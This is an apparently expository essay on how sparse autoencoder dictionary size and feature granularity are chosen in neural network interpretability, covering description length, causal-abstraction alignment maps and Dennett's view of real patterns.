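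### Decoders that find distinctions the network cannot use

Too weak a decoder can miss features. Suppose two features share one neuron, whose value is the first feature minus the second. Each feature is present on 1 per cent of inputs, independently. A positive value means the first is present, and a negative value means the second is. Mistakes occur only when both are present, on one input in 10,000. A decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers about 99 per cent of the variance in each feature, but Shi and colleagues show that no linear decoder can recover more than half. An analyst restricted to linear decoders might wrongly conclude that neither feature was properly represented.

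But increasing the decoder's power has no natural stopping point. If no two texts produce exactly the same activation, a decoder of unlimited power and precision could work out the whole text from its activation and then determine, for example, whether it contained a prime number of words. By this standard, every property of the text would be a feature of the network, and the resolution would reflect the decoder's abilities instead of the network's.

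Two results by Hänni and colleagues show that the problem arises even with linear decoders. The first proves that, with high probability, a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable to within a small error. The decoder for a pair adds the activations of neurons that both inputs push in the same direction and subtracts the activations of those they push in opposite directions. Being able to read the AND of "base64" and "digit" from a trained network in this way is therefore not evidence that training put it there.

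The second result concerns features that a decoder can separate but a later layer cannot combine. Suppose that the reading for each of two features lies between 0 and 0.499 when the feature is absent and between 0.501 and 1 when it is present. A decoder with a threshold at 0.5 always classifies them correctly. Now suppose that a neuron is meant to compute the AND of the features by adding the readings and subtracting 1. If both features are just barely present, it outputs 0.501 + 0.501 − 1 = 0.002. If one is strongly present and the other just barely absent, it outputs 1 + 0.499 − 1 = 0.499. The output is much larger in the second case, even though the AND is false.

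In this example, the network could solve the problem with extra neurons whose large weights push the readings towards 0 and 1. But Hänni and colleagues prove that in some cases no layer of the standard kind can make the AND separable, even though a linear decoder separates each of the original features perfectly. They therefore propose the stricter requirement that a feature's readout be close to 0 when the feature is absent and close to 1 when it is present. Features that meet this requirement can serve as inputs to further computation.

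This requirement excludes many distinctions that are too faint for the network to use, but it does not identify the ones the network does use, since the random layer meets the requirement for every pair of inputs.

### What a limit leaves open

A limit on how many features a network can compute does not determine how many it does compute. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, for example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with 50 neurons to apply the same simple nonlinear function to each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. When training penalized the square of each error, the network computed the function for half the inputs and ignored the rest. When training penalized higher powers, the network spread its errors much more evenly across all 100. In the fourth-power case, which they analysed in detail, each input used five to seven neurons and each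 neuron served ten to twelve inputs.

The number of neurons was the same in both cases, so capacity alone could not have predicted the result. The number of features a language model computes probably also depends on its training. If so, the number would still be a fact about the trained network rather than the analyst's choice, but nobody could calculate it from the network's size.

The limit also depends on how much error is acceptable. For 1,000 features, allowing errors on 40 per cent of inputs instead of 10 per cent lowers the guaranteed minimum from about 6,570 bits to about 1,250. Rare features are the most affected. If two tasks differ on a single input and the network may get that input wrong, it needs no extra bits to distinguish them. When a network has to compute only a small fraction of the possible ANDs, it can be right on most pairs of active inputs by always answering no.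 Adler and Shavit avoid this problem by testing only inputs where some answer is yes.

Many specific features rarely occur in natural text, and large dictionaries keep adding features of this kind. A network could omit nearly all of them and still meet a standard based on average error, but not one that requires the right answer whenever a feature occurs. The network's size does not determine which standard to use.

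Even knowing the exact number of features would not settle the boundaries between them. For example, eight evenly spaced points can be divided into three clusters in three equally good ways, with two, three and three points in some order. Similarly, the proofs about capacity start from a list of features someone has already specified. They establish what resources a network needs to compute those features, but not whether a network that responds to blue squares has one feature for them or separate features for "blue" and "square".

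The limit also allows several levels of granularity to be real. Even if researchers proved that a network computes exactly 200 features for base64 and no finer ones, a single base64 feature might still be enough for some predictions.

To count as the real one, a level needs some advantage besides being the finest. The finest level determines all the coarser ones but not the reverse. However, the individual numbers in an activation also determine every feature at every level, and they are poor units for explaining what a network does.

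## Whether some criterion can pick the resolution

A level of detail could stand out because it gives the shortest description of the activations, matches the distinctions that later layers make, or predicts the network's behaviour well for the effort involved. With any of these standards, the analyst would not have to pick a dictionary size directly. But Kleinberg's theorem about clustering is a reason to check whether the analyst is still making the same choice through another setting.

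### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send a network's activations to a receiver within an agreed error. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each activation, transmits which latents are active and how strongly. The *description length* is the total number of bits sent, and the best dictionary is the one that minimizes it.

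A sparser description is not always a shorter one, because it takes more bits to name a latent from a larger dictionary. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents uses 50 of them on each activation, and a dictionary of 65,536 reaches the same error with 45. If C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from D, naming the active ones costs

log₂ C(16,384, 50) ≈ 486 bits

log₂ C(65,536, 45) ≈ 534 bits

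The sparser code is 48 bits longer. Identifying the active latents would take fewer bits with the larger dictionary than with the smaller one only if the larger one used 40 or fewer.

The sender also has to transmit the strengths. At 7 bits each, the totals are 836 and 849 bits, so the smaller dictionary still needs fewer bits. At 10 bits each, the totals are 986 and 984, so the larger one needs fewer. The right number of bits per strength depends on the error tolerance, since Ayonrinde and colleagues round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows. A stricter tolerance can therefore change which dictionary has the lower total.

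So can the method of counting. For a rough comparison of codes, the paper uses a simple upper bound,

description length ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits per strength and D is the dictionary size. With 7 bits per strength, the bound gives 1,050 bits for the smaller dictionary and 1,035 for the larger, which is the opposite order from the exact count. The bound pays for listing the active latents in a particular order, which tells the receiver nothing, and this waste grows with the number of active latents.

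The paper applies the bound to a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, and gets 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376. The paper gives 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but its formula gives about 2,006, because the paper multiplied two terms that the formula adds. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also loses about 7 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the two alternatives lose none.

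A shorter message than any of these is possible if the receiver has a copy of GPT-2. The sender can transmit the text at about 16 bits per token, and the receiver can recompute every activation exactly. This explains nothing about the activations, so a short message is not enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require *independent additivity*, meaning that someone can understand each latent separately and add the explanations together. An ordinary SAE meets this requirement because its output is a sum, but running the whole network does not. Description length therefore selects a dictionary only from codes that the analyst already accepts as explanations.

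### Tolerance, data and the choice of code

To test the method, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, and compared those that reached the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had large dictionaries whose latents looked like whole digits, while the least sparse had small dictionaries whose latents looked like dots or fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description. Its latents looked like pen strokes that could be used in several digits.

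Nothing in the method specified strokes, so the result is encouraging. But the SAEs encoded images rather than a network's activations, and the comparison used only one tolerance.

The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small show how much the tolerance can matter. The table's last column applies the upper bound with 7 bits per strength. "Loss recovered" measures how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

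| Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 584 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 695 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 788 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 858 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 904 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% | 926 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 1,035 |

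Each doubling of the dictionary size lowers the error and lengthens the description, so the method always picks the smallest dictionary that meets the tolerance. An error tolerance of 2.8 gives 768 latents, and a tolerance of 1.2 gives 98,304. A full application of the method would also vary the sparsity at each size, which could change the dictionary selected at a given tolerance, but the analyst would still have to choose the tolerance.

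One way to avoid setting a tolerance is to include the remaining error in the quantity being minimised. Bricken and colleagues looked for such a measure, which would favour the dictionary with the least total information in the autoencoder and the data. The measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once could score better than sparser ones because they left less error.

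The amount of data matters because the sender transmits the dictionary only once. Each latent for GPT-2 Small consists of 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. If having the latent saves 20 bits whenever it is active, including it shortens the total message once it has been active 308 times. A latent that is active once in ten million tokens is therefore worth including in a dictionary for four billion tokens, but not in one for a billion. Ayonrinde and colleagues set the dictionary's length aside because it becomes negligible with enough data, but it matters most for rare latents. An analyst could make the choice of how much data to count less arbitrary by using the amount of text on which the network was trained.

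Description length can provide a reason to stop splitting latents, which sparsity alone cannot. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents that are never active together: "blue but not square", "square but not blue" and "blue square". The three latents always have a lower L0. But if the two properties are independent, specifying which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per input with two latents and 0.954 with three, so two latents give the shorter description. If the properties occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, the figure for three latents falls to 0.685, and splitting gives the shorter description. The choice then depends on the data distribution, which the analyst does not control.

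These figures assume that the sender encodes each latent separately. A code that used the fact that blue things are usually square would need 0.680 bits for either dictionary in the second case, because both carry the same information. Description length would then give no reason to prefer either. The preference comes from requiring that each latent make sense on its own.

Hierarchies of features raise the same issue. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that records whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is active. If 10 per cent of inputs concern animals and 4 per cent concern birds, this code uses 0.566 bits per input, while separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" use 0.570. The shortest description therefore keeps a general latent for animals. Dorrell proved that the standard sparsity penalty cannot keep a general latent when a more specific one depends on it. But minimising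 description length keeps the general latent only if the analyst allows codes of this kind, and the resulting code is less than 1 per cent shorter.

### "The" in physics

A standard based on a network's later computation might depend less on the analyst's code. Under this standard, two features are distinct if they affect later computation differently.

In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. The latent for "the" in abstract algebra and topology raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup", while the one for gravitation and field theory raises the probability of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". These are different features if a difference in effects is enough to distinguish one feature from another.

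But a network could produce the same differences with far fewer features, such as one for "the", which favours nouns and adjectives, and another for physics, which favours the vocabulary of physics. Together they would favour "Lagrangian". This is a *compositional code*, whereas a *local code* has a separate feature for each pair of word and subject. As with "blue square", the sparsity penalty might produce a dictionary of pairs even if the network represents "the" and physics separately.

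Bricken and colleagues accept this possibility but suspect that the network itself uses a local code to some extent. In the one-layer model they studied, each feature adds an amount to the score of every possible next token. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, so adding to a token's score multiplies its odds. Suppose "the" makes the odds of "Lagrangian" 10 times higher and a physics context makes them 20 times higher. Separate features for the two would together make the odds 200 times higher. If the odds in real text are 1,000 times higher, the model needs something specific to the combination to supply the missing factor of 5.

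The relevant test is therefore whether the effect of a pair differs from the combined effects of its parts. A model could make different predictions after "the" in physics and "the" in algebra whether it has one feature for each pair or separate features for the word and the subject. The test does not depend on a dictionary size, but the analyst still has to decide how large a difference counts, since few pairs are likely to have exactly the combined effects of their parts.

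The answer may also vary from layer to layer. In a one-layer model, no later layer can combine "the" with the physics context, so this layer has to represent the pair for the model to make the sharper prediction. A deeper network could represent the word and the context separately in an early layer and combine them later. Bricken and colleagues also suggest treating these latents as a two-dimensional family, with the word as one dimension and the context as the other, which would simplify the analysis whichever code the network used.

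A latent for the word "the" in physics text can be useful even if the network computes with "the" and physics separately. Software testers often divide a program's inputs into groups that it should treat alike and test each group, though the groups need not match any variable in the program. Similarly, an analyst could sort inputs into the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes and check that a network behaves consistently within each. The nine groups would then give a sound account of the network's behaviour on those inputs, whether it has six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination.

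The main risk of describing a network case by case is that the description won't cover unfamiliar inputs. An analyst who knows that the network represents colour and shape separately can predict its response to an untested combination, but could not do so from a list of tested combinations. For facts that a network has memorized, such as a celebrity's date of birth, single cases may be the right level of detail. Latents can therefore range from individual memorized inputs to the basic variables of the computation, and an analyst can use them without claiming that they are the network's own units.

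### Maps that can align anything

Researchers can test more directly whether a network has separate variables by swapping parts of its activations. To test colour and shape, for example, they could run the network on a blue square and a red circle, then replace the colour part of the first activation with that of the second. If colour is a separate variable, the network should respond as if it had seen a red square. They need an *alignment map* to specify which part of the activation represents colour. If such swaps have the effects that an algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

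Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two perfectly. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

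The reason is that each activation still identifies its input. A complicated enough map can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's output, and supply an activation that makes the network produce it. The map then contains the algorithm, even if the network doesn't implement it. An analyst using such maps could "confirm" that a network has six features for colours and shapes, or nine, or a single variable with nine values.

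The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia family of language models on sentences that introduce two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something. The algorithm they compared with the models has a variable for the order of the names. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer non-linear map, however, the algorithm matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began.

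Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test largely informative again. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their success followed the model's own performance fairly closely.

An analyst can also use a linear map to distinguish between some levels of granularity. If the directions for colours are at right angles to those for shapes, replacing the colour part of a square's activation with the part for red gives exactly the activation for a red square. No linear division of the activation allows this replacement if the network has nine unrelated directions, one for each colour-shape pair. A real network could fall between these cases, and the analyst would have to decide how accurate the replacement must be.

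Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the preference for linear maps. Other research suggests that a network might store some of its variables non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the network performed the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. One argument for linear maps is that a layer normally starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read a linearly encoded variable directly, but several layers together can read variables encoded in other ways.

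The analyst could also require the map to work on unfamiliar inputs. The non-linear maps passed an ordinary test on new sentences but failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This requirement excludes maps that rely on memorized names, though the analyst has to decide how different the test inputs should be.

A third option is to limit the map's complexity. Researchers have faced the same problem with probes, the classifiers they train to read properties from activations, and have never settled how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy. One proposal was to penalize the probe's description length, which would raise the earlier questions about codes and data again.

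### Patterns that repay the effort

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that patterns at several levels can be real and that the choice between them is practical. His subject is whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way to predict what people do.

One of Dennett's examples is a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. Suppose the picture shows five black bars, with some dots changed at random. A sender can describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If one dot in twenty has changed, the exceptions take about 258 bits, so the two together are much shorter than the full list of dots. If each dot is as likely to have changed as not, the exceptions take 900 bits and the pattern is gone. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

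Ayonrinde and colleagues use compression to choose the best description, while Dennett uses it only to decide which patterns are real, and several can qualify. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both make money, even if Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones may make more because he can bet faster. Which pattern is better for the bettor depends on how much errors cost and how much calculation he can do.

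On this view, the single base64 latent and the three more specific ones can all describe real patterns, each suited to different predictions.

This holds even when a system has a finest level. In the Game of Life, a simple rule determines which cells on a grid are on or off at the next step. Some groups of cells, such as *gliders*, move across the grid while keeping their form, and enough of them can be combined to build a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the computer's moves perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells. An observer who recognized the game could predict them in seconds by looking for good chess moves, with some risk of error. The cells are the basic units, but for most purposes they are the wrong level for predicting a chess game.

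Patterns could become too easy to find, because a complicated enough way of reading the data could reveal almost any pattern, just as a complicated map can align an untrained network with an algorithm. Dennett rules out the simplest trick, giving each picture a short name. A general system would need names for all possible pictures, and those names would need as many bits as the pictures.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) offers a stronger safeguard. It judges a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the system as having that pattern, and argues that a short program can compute the interpretation when the pattern is well instantiated. An interpretation that looked up every input would need a very long program, so it would fail. This answers the worry well, but it does not pick out a single level, because short programs might exist for both the coarse base64 pattern and the finer ones.

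A pattern in a network's behaviour may also fail to correspond to anything the network represents. Dennett allows this for beliefs, comparing rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which shape a bird's wings although nothing in the bird represents them. The standard for features is stricter, because a feature is by definition something the network represents or computes with. An analyst can respond by requiring a description to predict both the network's ordinary behaviour and the effects of changing its activations. Dennett holds that a predictive pattern identifies a cause, which experimenters can test by varying it.

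### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several SAE dictionary sizes and using the one that works best for the task, such as detecting a property, removing knowledge from a model or steering its behaviour. They admit that their methods do not determine which size suits which task.

Their own SAEs for GPT-2 Small present an analyst with much the same choice as Jones and Brown. The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest but raises the loss recovered only from 91.5 to 98.0 per cent, and the last doubling adds 0.2 points. The smallest could be enough for a rough survey of what the layer represents. Someone looking for a rare behaviour might need the largest, because a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million barely affects the average loss.

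Leask and colleagues reached this position after failing to find indivisible units, but the position does not depend on that failure. The Game of Life has indivisible units, and the choice of level there is still a practical one. An analyst can therefore follow their advice without deciding whether a network has atomic features.

The advice also limits the analyst's choice, because the network determines which dictionaries perform well at a given task. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, which offers elaborate patterns, though no one has become rich by betting on them. If several dictionaries perform equally well, the analyst can choose the easiest to use.

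Two descriptions that are equally reliable overall can still disagree about an important case. Dennett thinks that when the descriptions are of someone's beliefs, there may be no deeper fact about which is right, even after the event, because a defender of either can dismiss its failures as noise. An analyst who notices such a disagreement about a network can run the model on the relevant input to see what it does, although both descriptions may still predict the rest of its behaviour equally well.
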